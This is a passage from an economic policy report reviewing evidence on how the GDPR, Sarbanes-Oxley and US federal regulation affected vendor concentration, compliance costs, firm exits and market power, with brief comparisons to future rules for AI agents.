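In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) counted the vendors on 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned each homepage just before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the vendor market had risen by 17%. The journal version, published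 in 2023, gives the same figures.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site: before / one week after / end of 2018 | HHI: before / one week after / end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.5 / 12.4 / 14.6 | 146 / 171 / 146 |
| Advertising | 4.4 / 3.3 / 4.1 | 348 / 436 / 367 |
| Hosting | 1.8 / 1.6 / 1.9 | 1,892 / 1,936 / 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 1.3 / 1.1 / 1.2 | 4,116 / 4,355 / 4,093 |
| Social media | 0.8 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 4,251 / 4,412 / 4,103 |

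The overall index of 171 understates concentration because it pools very different services and counts each Google product as a separate vendor. Google's combined share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Squaring those shares gives about 829 and 1,018, so if the index treated Google as one company, Google alone would have added nearly 190 points. Without Google and Facebook, the index falls slightly, from 46 to 43, so those two companies account for the whole rise in concentration.

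Google Analytics fell from 78% of the sites to 72%, and Facebook from 50% to 45%, but most of their rivals lost a larger share of their customers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, then dropped one of the two, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. But not all category leaders did as well: sites kept Taboola, the largest vendor of "native" ads that imitate a site's own articles, in only 22% of such choices, though there were just 23 of them.

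Johnson and colleagues have only one scan from before the deadline and no control group, and they call their estimates descriptive. Still, it is hard to think of another cause for the drop. Three quarters of it came within days of the deadline, and vendor use had been roughly flat in the two months before, according to outside data. Three months later, the researchers visited the same sites from the United States and France, and the US visitor encountered 1.4 more vendors on average. A general change in web technology would not have produced that difference.

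A more serious limitation is that the study counts links rather than revenue. A vendor that serves a thousand hobby blogs counts as much in the index as one that serves a thousand newspapers. When Johnson and colleagues weighted the links by each site's traffic, concentration rose by the same 17%, but they could not observe prices or revenues. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of company filings, which suggested that Google's and Facebook's revenues grew faster in 2018 than Europe's digital advertising market.

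### How cautious buyers drop small vendors

Before the GDPR, economists mostly expected website visitors to be the ones who favoured large companies. The law often requires a site to get consent for the data it shares, and people may be more willing to consent when they know the company.

Johnson and colleagues separate visitors' choices from the website's. Their scanning software never clicks on anything, so it records the vendors a site loads before any visitor has agreed or refused. Sites might still have cut their vendor lists in advance to make them look more familiar, but then concentration should have risen more on sites that asked for consent. The vendor concentration index rose by 25 points both on the 14% of sites with a known consent or cookie-notice tool and on the sites without one. They also cite a separate survey of 1,000 popular EU sites in which none named its vendors on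 the first consent screen, so visitors could hardly have preferred Google to a smaller company whose name they never saw.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* why the managers who choose a website's vendors had reason to be cautious. Under the GDPR, a website cannot hand its responsibility to a vendor. It has to make sure that the vendor's data processing follows the law, it may be jointly responsible if the vendor breaks the law, and its users can sue it for the resulting damage. If a site cannot judge how risky a vendor is, the easiest way to reduce its exposure is to drop the vendor.

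A hypothetical example shows why this falls on small vendors. A newspaper's website uses one large advertising vendor that brings in €5,000 a month and ten small ones that bring in €200 each. After the law takes effect, each vendor costs the newspaper €300 a month in contract reviews and legal risk. The large vendor still earns the newspaper €4,700 a month, but each small one now loses it €100. The newspaper drops all ten, and the large vendor's share of the site's advertising income rises from 71% to 100%. This happens even if the small vendors comply perfectly, and regardless of their own compliance costs, because the newspaper pays the same €300 for each vendor however little income that vendor brings in.

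Using a well-known vendor can also lower the €300 itself. Peukert and colleagues suggest that sites may prefer vendors with the resources to survive a legal challenge. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a big vendor may draw the regulator's attention away from the site.

The pattern of cuts fits this account fairly well. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors likely to use personal data and by 6% among the rest. The difference would probably have been smaller if sites had only been dropping vendors they didn't need. Fines are a share of global revenue, so a site with few European readers risks as much as one with many but has less to gain. Sites with a small European audience did cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a mostly European one.

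The evidence gives less support to fixed compliance costs as the cause, at least in 2018. Vendors driven out by such costs would have disappeared from the data, but very few sizable ones did. A few mobile-advertising companies announced that they were leaving Europe, but the largest vendor to disappear in the first week had been on only 78 sites. By December, vendors that had left accounted for 2.0% of the original links, and new vendors for about the same share. However, fixed costs act slowly, and seven months is a short time for a firm to run out of money.

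Google's own conduct is harder to rule out as a cause. In 2018 neither Google nor Facebook had joined the advertising industry's common system for passing on users' consent choices, so keeping them meant extra work for sites, but sites kept them anyway. Johnson and colleagues take this to suggest that websites' preferences, rather than pressure from vendors, raised concentration. It may equally show that sites depended on these vendors, since few can afford to lose their main source of advertising income. Without data on prices and contract terms, nobody can say how much of Google's advantage came from a better product and how much from its bargaining power.

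### A second measurement, with a much smaller result

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, with 21 observations before the deadline and 12 after. This let them separate the change at the deadline from the trend before it, which Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg could not do. They also sorted the sites by location and audience into four groups with different legal exposure.

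| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Immediate change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU site, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU site, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows why a simple comparison between Europe and the rest of the world fails. Treating those sites as unaffected would shrink the estimated effect on EU sites with EU audiences from 7.6% to 5.4%. Some of these sites may have wanted a single version for all visitors, or may have expected similar laws at home. Piracy sites, which have little reason to worry about data-protection rules, did behave like a control group, with no significant change.

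Concentration rose here as well, but by much less. The index for the whole market rose 1.7%, or 16 points, from about 951, and Google's share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Google's gain adds about 16 points to the index by itself, so it again accounts for the entire increase. Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in visitor analytics and 0.4 in advertising, where vendors handle a lot of personal data. It fell by 1.1 percentage points in video players and 0.4 in content delivery.

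In an early version of the paper, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues summarized this by saying that most firms lost market share, a claim people still repeat. The published version, however, reports that the market shrank and Google's share grew, but finds no significant change in the average share of other firms. That average was about 0.001%, so any loss would be hard to measure.

Two studies of the same event thus found that concentration rose by 17% and by 1.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from where the data were collected. Peukert and colleagues, who found the smaller rise, used data from servers in California, and sites often showed American visitors a version with more vendors. Their sample also includes many more obscure websites, and their regression on the concentration index has only 37 observations. The larger estimate is the better guide for a visitor in Europe, though the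 smaller one may be closer for the position of vendors worldwide.

The teams also differ on which sites cut back most. Johnson and colleagues report the deepest cuts at popular sites with many ads, while Peukert and colleagues find that the change came mostly from sites outside the world's top thousand. One likely reason is that the first team counts vendors and the second measures percentages. A large site that drops four of its 40 vendors cuts more vendors, but a smaller percentage, than a site that drops one of five.

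### Why the vendors came back

By December 2018 the average site in the first study used as many vendors as before the deadline, and the overall index had returned to 146. Advertising was the furthest from recovering of the four largest categories. Sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors, and concentration among those vendors was 6% higher.

Johnson and colleagues tried to explain the rebound. They could attribute only 1.4% of it to sites installing consent tools and then feeling safe to hire vendors again, and about 2% to vendors that left Europe and returned. The industry had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, and if that growth continued, it would explain roughly a fifth of the rebound. In that case the recovery was not quite complete, because without the GDPR the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December.

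The effect faded for the market as a whole, but a typical vendor did not win back most of the customers it lost in May. Only 32% of the links that sites cut in the first week had returned by the end of the year, though some of the lost links would have ended anyway because sites often change vendors. Most of the rebound came from sites signing up with existing vendors they had not used before.

The remaining candidate is weak enforcement. Regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but did not fine anyone in it until the end of 2020. In the 2020 draft of *Privacy & market concentration*, the three economists build a model in which a website chooses its vendors to maximise

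$$(1 - \varphi - 0.04\,\alpha)\,R(q) - \sum_i p_i q_i$$

$R(q)$ is the site's revenue, which rises with the services $q$ it buys from vendors at prices $p$. $\varphi$ is the share of revenue spent on the goods the site sells, which is zero for a newspaper funded by advertising. $\alpha$ is the site's estimate of the probability that it will have to pay the 4% fine. When $\alpha$ rises, each vendor is worth less to the site, so the site drops the least efficient vendors first and concentration rises. When sites stop expecting fines, the process reverses.

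The model predicts the right direction but too small an effect. Even if an advertising-funded site were certain to be fined, it would lose only 4% of its revenue. By the model's formula, that would cut the number of vendors by 2% to 4%, far less than the actual 15%. Sites with thin margins would react more strongly, because losing 4% of revenue can wipe out much of their profit. Other sites must have feared something besides the fine, such as lawsuits and legal fees, or overestimated the danger in the first weeks. That would also help explain why so much of the reaction was temporary.

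The number of vendors setting cookies also rose again, even for visitors who had not given consent. This is evidence against the more charitable explanation that sites spent the summer learning to comply.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, the paper estimates that the law reduces both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. The remaining apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

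The estimate of entry, if it is right, is much stronger evidence for the fears about agent rules than anything in the vendor data. A market can recover after its leaders lose a few customers, but nobody can recover products that were never launched, because they leave no trace.

A response published by the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the paper mistook Google's removal of outdated apps for an effect of the GDPR. Google had let these apps accumulate for ten years and began its first large purge in 2018. The timing supports this explanation, since the Play Store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 alone, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and about half a million more by the end of April. The count then held steady for a month before falling again from 19 May. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. Its store held the same number of apps in the first and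 second quarters of 2018, and its decline over the following quarters was similar to its decline before the law. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had eliminated a third of the world's Android apps.

Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies and concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits. The daily figures make this hard to accept for the apps that left before May. The objection is weaker for their figure on new apps, since a purge of old apps does not stop anyone from launching a new one. But according to the University of Oxford response, Google was also tightening its automatic review and changing its search rankings, either of which could have discouraged newcomers. The response, however, compares total counts in two very different stores, does not estimate the GDPR's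 effect, and acknowledges that the law may have made some apps unviable. The claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps does not look sound. The law may have caused part of the halving in new apps, but nobody can tell how much without Google's records of the apps it removed or rejected.

### Data costs, investment and profits

Demirer and colleagues make a cleaner comparison than the studies of websites and apps. They used records from a large cloud-computing provider, which bills customers for data storage and computing, to study about 37,000 firms that operated only in Europe or only in the United States. They compared European firms with American ones in the same industry and with similar cloud use. Before the GDPR, cloud use followed similar trends in the two groups. Two years after it, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing. This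 effect had not faded, unlike the drop in website vendors.

The researchers then ask how large a rise in the price of data would have caused such a change. They estimate that firms mostly cannot replace data with computing, and from this they calculate an average price rise of 22%, with 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers. Larger firms faced smaller increases, which is consistent with the fear of entrenchment.

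Firms' total variable costs rose by only about 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing, because data make up just 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, and that spending is a small part of their budgets. A software firm with variable costs of €1 million a year would pay about €6,000 more. Even if a small firm paid twice the average, the increase would rarely put it out of business.

These figures leave out fixed costs, which in theory are the greater threat to the number of firms in a market. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for the largest. Consultancies and industry bodies ran most of these surveys, so the levels may be too high. The ratio is more informative, since the largest companies spend about 40 times as much but often have thousands of times the revenue.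 The cloud study also includes only firms that were already regular customers before the law took effect, so it misses any start-ups that never launched.

Venture capital data show the effect on new firms more directly. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared technology ventures in the EU with those in the United States and found that EU ventures attracted less investment after the GDPR took effect. Johnson and colleagues note that the size of the effect varied with the strictness of the national regulator, which makes coincidence less likely. The comparison may still exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves €10 million from a start-up in Berlin to one in Boston, the gap between the two regions widens by €20 million, although Europe has lost only €10 million. The study is also explicitly about the short run, and investment could have fallen because investors were waiting until they understood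 the law.

The main evidence on profits is a 2022 working paper by Frey, Presidente and Chen, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*. It reported that firms more exposed to the GDPR became less profitable, and that profits fell more at small technology companies and hardly at all at big ones. This supports the claim that the burden was unequal, but it does not show that large firms gained from their rivals' costs, since their own profits did not rise. The *Journal*'s figures on Google's and Facebook's revenue suggest a gain more strongly, but both companies were growing fast before the law.

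### When enforcement returned

Johnson and colleagues were still scanning websites in 2020 and 2021, when two events drew site owners' attention back to the GDPR. In the autumn of 2020 the advertising industry introduced a new version of its consent system, which required sites to review their vendors one by one. Between August and the end of October the average number of vendors fell by 7%, and the concentration index rose from 162 to 186. After fining Google €100 million in December 2020, the French regulator CNIL set a deadline of 1 April 2021 for complying with its cookie rules. In the four weeks around that deadline vendor use fell by a further 4%, and the index rose from 179 to 190.

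The index thus stood 30% above its level before the GDPR, and higher than at its 2018 peak, a week after the deadline. The whole difference should not be attributed to the law, because vendor use had already begun to decline in early 2020, well before either event, and many other things changed on the web over such a long period. But the short, sharp movements around the two dates repeat the pattern of 2018. They also count against the idea that Google's refusal to join the industry's consent system had distorted the first result, since Google agreed to adopt the new version.

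The fall in concentration in late 2018 is therefore weak evidence that markets absorb such rules. It happened while nobody was enforcing the law against websites, and concentration rose again when sites had to review their vendors and a regulator set a date. A rule that regulators enforced from the start might well have had a more lasting effect.

Regulators later fined the market leaders too. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines worth more than €3 billion. One fine against Meta (Facebook's parent company) and one against Amazon made up about €1.9 billion of that. A quarter of the fines were below €2,000 and went to small businesses. In the model in *Safety vs. Performance*, closer scrutiny of a famous firm opens the market to newcomers, so the large fines might be expected to help Google's rivals. The vendor data suggest the opposite for the months around Google's first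 cookie fine, perhaps because websites care more about their own risk of being fined than about their supplier's.

The shift towards large vendors was real, but its size depends on how it is measured. Google gained about three percentage points among the vendors that a European visitor encountered, and 0.3 points in the wider sample. In most categories the shift lasted for months. In advertising it was still visible at the end of 2018, and across the market it reappeared when the pressure returned. This does not prove entrenchment, because Google led these markets before the GDPR and no study has measured whether a challenger would now find it harder to overtake Google. The findings most relevant to future challengers, those on new apps and venture investment, are either disputed or limited to the short run.

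The finding about how buyers behaved probably applies best to AI agents. A shop that is liable for an agent it cannot inspect is in much the same position as a website was when GDPR took effect in May 2018, and it may drop a small vendor long before compliance costs put that vendor out of business.

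## Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley: audit costs and exits from public markets

The GDPR studies provide a lot of evidence on how buyers react to legal risk, but less on what a firm pays to prove that it obeys a rule. That cost is much better documented for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. The Act applies to public companies, which sell shares to the public and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These companies publish what they pay their auditors, so researchers can compare costs at firms of very different sizes.

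### A duty to prove that controls work

The Act makes chief executives certify their companies' reports, requires independent audit committees and bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Its most expensive part is Section 404, which concerns internal controls. An internal control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors and fraud, such as a rule that one employee enters a refund and another approves it.

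Section 404(a) requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes this task as documenting, testing and assessing the controls. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to test the controls and report on whether they are effective.

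Congress had required public companies to have such controls since 1977, and in 2002 it began requiring them to produce evidence. Many companies wrote their controls down for the first time to comply, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. A shop that already limited its refund agent to €200 would face a similar change if it then had to document the limit, test it, and pay an outsider to test it again.

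Small companies had trouble with the controls themselves as well as the paperwork. In GAO's survey, about 60% of the small companies that answered found it difficult to separate duties, because a finance team of two has few people to check each other's work. A small firm whose AI agent needs human approval for large payments may have the same problem. But a company with one office and a simple product has fewer controls to test.

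Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley calls for a yearly assessment, for which auditors can test a sample of transactions. The law is therefore good evidence about the cost of proving compliance, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of governing each action an agent takes.

### What small companies paid

Companies with at least $75 million in shares held by the public (their "public float") began complying with Section 404 in late 2004. Among the companies that did so, those with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue. Those worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. Gates and Leuschner (2007), in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, reproduce GAO's figures for the sizes in between:

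| Market value ($ million) | 2004, with Section 404 report | 2004, no Section 404 report | Difference in 2004 | 2003, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 700–1,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 500–700 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 250–500 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 75–250 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0–75 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

*Median audit fees in dollars per $100 of revenue.*

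In 2003, before Section 404 applied to anyone, the smallest companies already paid about nine times as much in audit fees per dollar of revenue as the largest. Part of an audit costs much the same at any company, so small companies have always paid more relative to their revenue. Fees nearly doubled for both groups in 2004, so the ratio stayed at about nine, but the difference in fees grew from $0.57 to $1.01 per $100 of revenue.

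Not all of that increase came from Section 404. Fees also rose at small companies that filed no report on their controls, from $0.64 to $0.79 per $100 of revenue, perhaps because auditors faced new oversight and more legal risk. A better estimate of Section 404's own cost is the difference in 2004 fees between companies that filed a report and those that didn't, which was $0.35 per $100 for the smallest companies and $0.06 for the largest. At those rates, a company with $50 million in revenue would pay $175,000, and one with $2 billion would pay $1.2 million. The second company has 40 times the revenue but pays only about seven times as much, so the cost rises with size, but less than proportionally.

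The figure for the smallest companies is based on only 66 firms out of 2,263. Some of them reported on their controls voluntarily, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Audit fees also exclude companies' internal spending. Of the 158 small companies that answered GAO's survey, 81% had hired a separate accounting firm or consultant, at fees ranging from $3,000 to more than $1.4 million. Some said their finance chiefs and accounting staff had spent up to 90% of their time on complying with the Act in the period before their first report. Only 27% of the companies GAO approached responded, and companies with more complaints may have been more likely to respond.

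Some of the first-year expense came from poor timing. The SEC approved the auditing standard for testing controls in June 2004, five months before the first companies' deadline. Auditors interpreted it inconsistently, and few had staff trained in this kind of testing. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties in the AI Act may avoid the same problem if the technical standards arrive well before the new dates.

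### Either side of $75 million

The $75 million line allows a cleaner estimate. A company with a public float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, except that only the first had to comply. If audit fees jump at the line, the rule is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and Peter Iliev used it in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (*Journal of Finance*, 2010). According to a summary by Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm, an earlier draft of the paper found that audit fees effectively doubled for the companies that had to comply.

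The method needs a correction when some companies below the line comply voluntarily. Suppose 95% of companies just above the line comply, 15% of those just below it do, and audit fees are 40% higher just above the line than just below it. Crossing the line changes whether a company complies in only 80% of cases, so the estimated effect of compliance is 40% divided by 0.8, or a 50% increase in fees.

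Jenny McCallen and three colleagues applied this version to companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. In a 2019 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they put the extra cost at 50% of audit fees and 25% of general overhead. The second figure seems high for a single rule. Overhead includes sales staff and executive pay, which may differ between companies for many other reasons.

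In their results, the difference in costs did not shrink immediately in 2007, when the companies below the line had to start assessing their own controls. This suggests that the outside auditor's test was the expensive part. If the same is true of agents, a rule that lets a small provider assess its own controls will cost it far less than one that requires an independent audit. The extra cost fell in 2009 and 2010, when regulators thought companies had grown less attentive to their controls. It returned to its early level in 2011, after inspectors began pressing auditors harder. The GDPR's effect on website vendors also faded and then returned with enforcement.

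More recent figures are lower. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023 and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, because some companies pay their auditors for a practice run. Companies can now hire experienced consultants and buy software that barely existed in 2004, and a 2007 auditing standard removed some procedures. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies, and people in the industry disagree about the trend. One audit committee member reported that the hours auditors spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024.

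Even if the cost fell, small companies still paid proportionately more than large ones after the 2007 standard, according to *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012).

The estimates based on the cutoff apply only to companies near it. They are less reliable if companies hold down their float to stay exempt, a practice that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) uses to estimate regulatory costs. A company with $75 million in public shares is also far bigger than most start-ups, so the same audit would burden a start-up more.

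### What the audits achieved

The Act seems to have improved how companies run their accounts. In GAO's 2006 survey, 64% of the small companies reported greater awareness of their internal controls, and 67% reported better documentation of their business processes.

The evidence that the auditor's test makes published accounts more reliable is weaker. McCallen and her colleagues found no improvement among companies required to have the test, compared with similar companies that were not. According to SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reported by GAO, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies had to correct a material error in their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of companies in the next size group, where the test was compulsory. The rate was 4.0% for newly listed companies with a temporary exemption, but these companies are also younger, which may explain the difference.

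A 2023 study that GAO cites examined companies whose accounts later turned out to be wrong. Auditors had warned of ineffective controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which helps reliable firms only if unreliable ones cannot get it.

Investors still appear to place some value on the test. Several studies found that companies with the temporary exemption had to sell their shares at a deeper discount when they first listed, and so paid more for capital. Whitehouse (2017) reported a study in which the savings from exempting small companies did not appear to leave investors better off. The exemption can therefore hurt a small company, though the discount may also reflect other disclosures that these companies may omit.

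### Who left the stock market

A public company can escape the Act by going private, which means a private buyer takes all its shares. It can also "go dark" by ceasing to file reports with the SEC while its shares continue to trade on a less regulated market. GAO counted 143 companies that left in one of these ways in 2001 and 245, or 2% of all public companies, in 2004. Almost a quarter of those that left between 2003 and early 2005 had not been trading on any market.

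These counts cannot establish the cause, because low share prices and private buyers' plentiful cash could also explain them. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley (2009), in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, therefore used foreign companies as a comparison. They measured the proportion of acquired public companies that went to private rather than public buyers, and compared the change in that proportion in the United States with the change abroad. Only a public buyer would have to bring the company's controls up to the Act's standard, so the Act should have shifted sales towards private buyers.

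Sarbanes-Oxley did not raise the likelihood that a company being sold would go to a private buyer when companies of all sizes are taken together. Among small companies, that likelihood rose by 53% in the first year relative to foreign companies, according to RAND (2006), which published an early version of the paper. The 53% is a relative increase, not the share of small companies that left public markets. If private buyers had previously bought 20 of every 100 small companies sold, they would now buy about 31. RAND reports that the effect appeared only below a market value of about $20 million and had disappeared at every size after five quarters.

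Section 404 does not easily explain the timing. The small companies were sold in the year after July 2002, which ended more than a year before the section applied to any company. The SEC then repeatedly postponed it for companies of their size, and in 2010 Congress exempted such companies from the auditor's test altogether. The companies that sold may have left to avoid a cost that mostly never came. Kamar and colleagues think that the companies least suited to the new rules left early, which would also explain why the effect ended so soon. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the Act's effect from that of the closer scrutiny that courts, stock exchanges and investors were applying at the same time.

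Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, studied about 480 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, about 300 of them in 2003 and 2004. A company could go dark if it had fewer than 300 shareholders on its books. A bank or broker counted as one shareholder however many clients it held shares for, so companies with thousands of investors qualified. The number of companies going private did not rise over the same period. GAO's count includes both groups, so much of the increase it found probably came from companies that went dark.

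Most of these companies said they wanted to save money, but their share prices fell by about 10% on average when they announced the decision. A saving alone should have raised them. Leuz and colleagues offer two explanations. Investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that the company was in worse shape than they had thought, or they may have suspected that its managers wanted to avoid scrutiny. Each explanation seems to fit some companies. Those with weak governance and a lot of spare cash were more likely to go dark, and their shares fell further. Afterwards, few companies published even information that cost little to publish, such as accounts on their own websites. So some of the exits that critics blame on the Act were by companies that investors had good reason to want monitored.

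### Leaving the stock market and leaving the product market

These studies measure what companies paid and whether they kept their shares registered. They don't measure whether Sarbanes-Oxley drove small firms out of business, though people often cite them as evidence that it did. A valve manufacturer with 8% of its market still has the same customers and the same 8% the day after it deregisters its shares, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for valves does not change.

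The Act could still have weakened small competitors gradually. Companies outside the stock market have fewer ways to raise money, though more than 80% of the small companies in GAO's 2006 survey saw no effect on their access to capital or had no basis to judge. Compliance also used up money that companies might have invested, and 39% said they had delayed or cancelled spending on information technology. Earlier research cited by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance linked the Act to lower investment and less risk-taking. A study in GAO's 2025 review found that companies spent more on research and development after Congress relaxed the rules for newly listed firms in 2012. None of this measures market share, but firms that invest less usually become weaker rivals.

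The Act could have entrenched incumbents more directly by discouraging start-ups from listing on the stock market. Venture capitalists told GAO that small private companies were increasingly merging or selling themselves because listing had become the more expensive option. If the buyers were incumbents, the Act would have helped them absorb future challengers, but GAO did not count these sales or identify the buyers. The share of new listings by companies with revenue of $25 million or less fell from 70% in 1999 to less than half in 2004, but 1999 was the height of the dot-com boom and listings had begun to decline before the Act. The longer trend is also hard to interpret. SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) reports that the number of companies filing on its domestic forms fell by 15% between 2004 and 2024, while private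 capital markets grew.

Research on the Act has focused on fees, share prices, listings and the quality of accounts. The nearest thing to evidence about market shares is GAO's data on which accounting firms gained and lost audit clients. In 2003 and 2004, 1,006 companies left one of the four largest accounting firms, and 651 of them, mostly small companies, moved to a mid-sized or small firm. By 2004, mid-sized and small firms audited 30% of public companies, up from 22% in 2002.

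The large accounting firms gave up much of this business themselves. Section 404 had created more work than they could staff, so they kept the clients that paid most and dropped many that were small or risky. Of the departing companies whose auditors had doubted that they could stay in business, 92% moved to a smaller accounting firm. This is almost the reverse of what happened under the GDPR, where cautious buyers dropped small suppliers. Yet the four largest firms still audited companies with 98% of all public-company revenue, about one percentage point less than before. Some small accounting firms stopped auditing public companies because they merged or did not register with the new audit regulator.

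Auditors gained from the Act and have reason to defend it. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the auditor's test to companies with a public float of at least $2 billion (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, notes that it would exempt about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed. US accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees (Umesh, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, 2026). The Act's beneficiaries thus include companies that sell compliance, whereas Stigler's theory would lead one to look among the companies a rule regulates. Providers of runtime controls for AI agents could come to have the same interest in defending the rules that create demand for their products.

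A company could escape Sarbanes-Oxley by leaving the public markets and still keep its customers. A start-up that sells a recruitment agent in the EU will not have that option, because the AI Act's duties apply to its product no matter who owns the company. To avoid them, it would have to withdraw the agent or redesign it so that it no longer counts as high-risk. Fewer firms may leave because doing so is harder, but each withdrawal would remove a competitor from the market, which a stock-market delisting does not.

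## Evidence across industries: when regulation concentrates markets and when it does not

The GDPR and Sarbanes-Oxley are only two laws, and there is little good data on what happened to small firms' sales under either. Economists who study many rules at once can track jobs, sales and prices across hundreds of industries, but they need a common way to measure rules as different as a pollution limit and a food-safety standard. They also have to account for reverse causation. Concentrated industries may end up with more rules because large firms are good at lobbying for the ones they want. Regulation and concentration would then rise together even if the rules had no effect on competition.

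### Fifty years of rules in dollars

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) measures rules by their cost to firms, using the estimates US agencies must make for every major rule they issue. Singla found exact annual figures for 400 major federal rules and trained a language-processing model on them to extract the costs of the rest, about 3,000 rules in all. The data cover environmental, workplace-safety, food-safety and similar rules from 1970 to 2018, but not licensing, price controls or financial regulation, for which agencies publish no such estimates. By 2018 the rules issued since 1970 were costing firms almost $1 trillion a year, or about 5% of US GDP.

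To limit reverse causation, Singla compares small and large workplaces in the same industry, state and year. Anything that draws regulators to an industry as a whole affects both groups, so it cannot explain why one grows and the other shrinks. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% in small workplaces and rose by 1.4% in large ones. The gap was 7.7% between workplaces with fewer than five employees and those with 1,000 or more. The groups had followed similar trends before the costs rose.

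Singla also checked rules that agencies proposed but never adopted, and found no effect on concentration. This is a useful test because an industry that was going to concentrate anyway should have done so whether or not the rule passed. But another of Singla's findings weakens it. In comments to regulators, large firms opposed proposals that affected only large firms with a probability of 64.5%, and supported proposals that also affected small firms with a probability of 81%. If their support helps a rule pass, the adopted rules are not a random selection, and large firms may have pushed hardest where small rivals were already struggling.

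Singla's best-known result is that regulation explains 31% of the rise in market power as measured by the HHI, and 37% as measured by markups (prices relative to costs) at the largest tenth of firms. Singla multiplied each estimated effect by the growth in regulatory costs and divided the result by the actual rise in concentration or markups. These percentages are much less certain than the comparison of small and large workplaces. A comparison within industries measures how far large firms pulled ahead of small ones, not how much of a national trend the rules caused. The HHI also covers only companies listed on the stock market, so it rises when small companies delist, as some did after Sarbanes-Oxley, even if they keep all their customers.

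Singla reports an average cost of $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones, but some of that gap comes from assuming that every cost is fixed, and so the same for every workplace. If a rule costs an industry $10 million a year and covers 1,000 workplaces, the method assigns $10,000 to each. That is $1,000 per employee in a workplace of ten and $10 per employee in a workplace of 1,000.

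Retail was an exception, with small firms facing lower regulatory costs than large ones. Singla's charts show concentration in retail falling as small firms' relative costs fell. In manufacturing, small firms' relative costs and concentration both rose. Small firms also did worse in industries that rely heavily on outside finance. Venture-funded agent start-ups rely on it too, but the largest part of the costs Singla measured came from environmental rules, which often require machinery rather than software.

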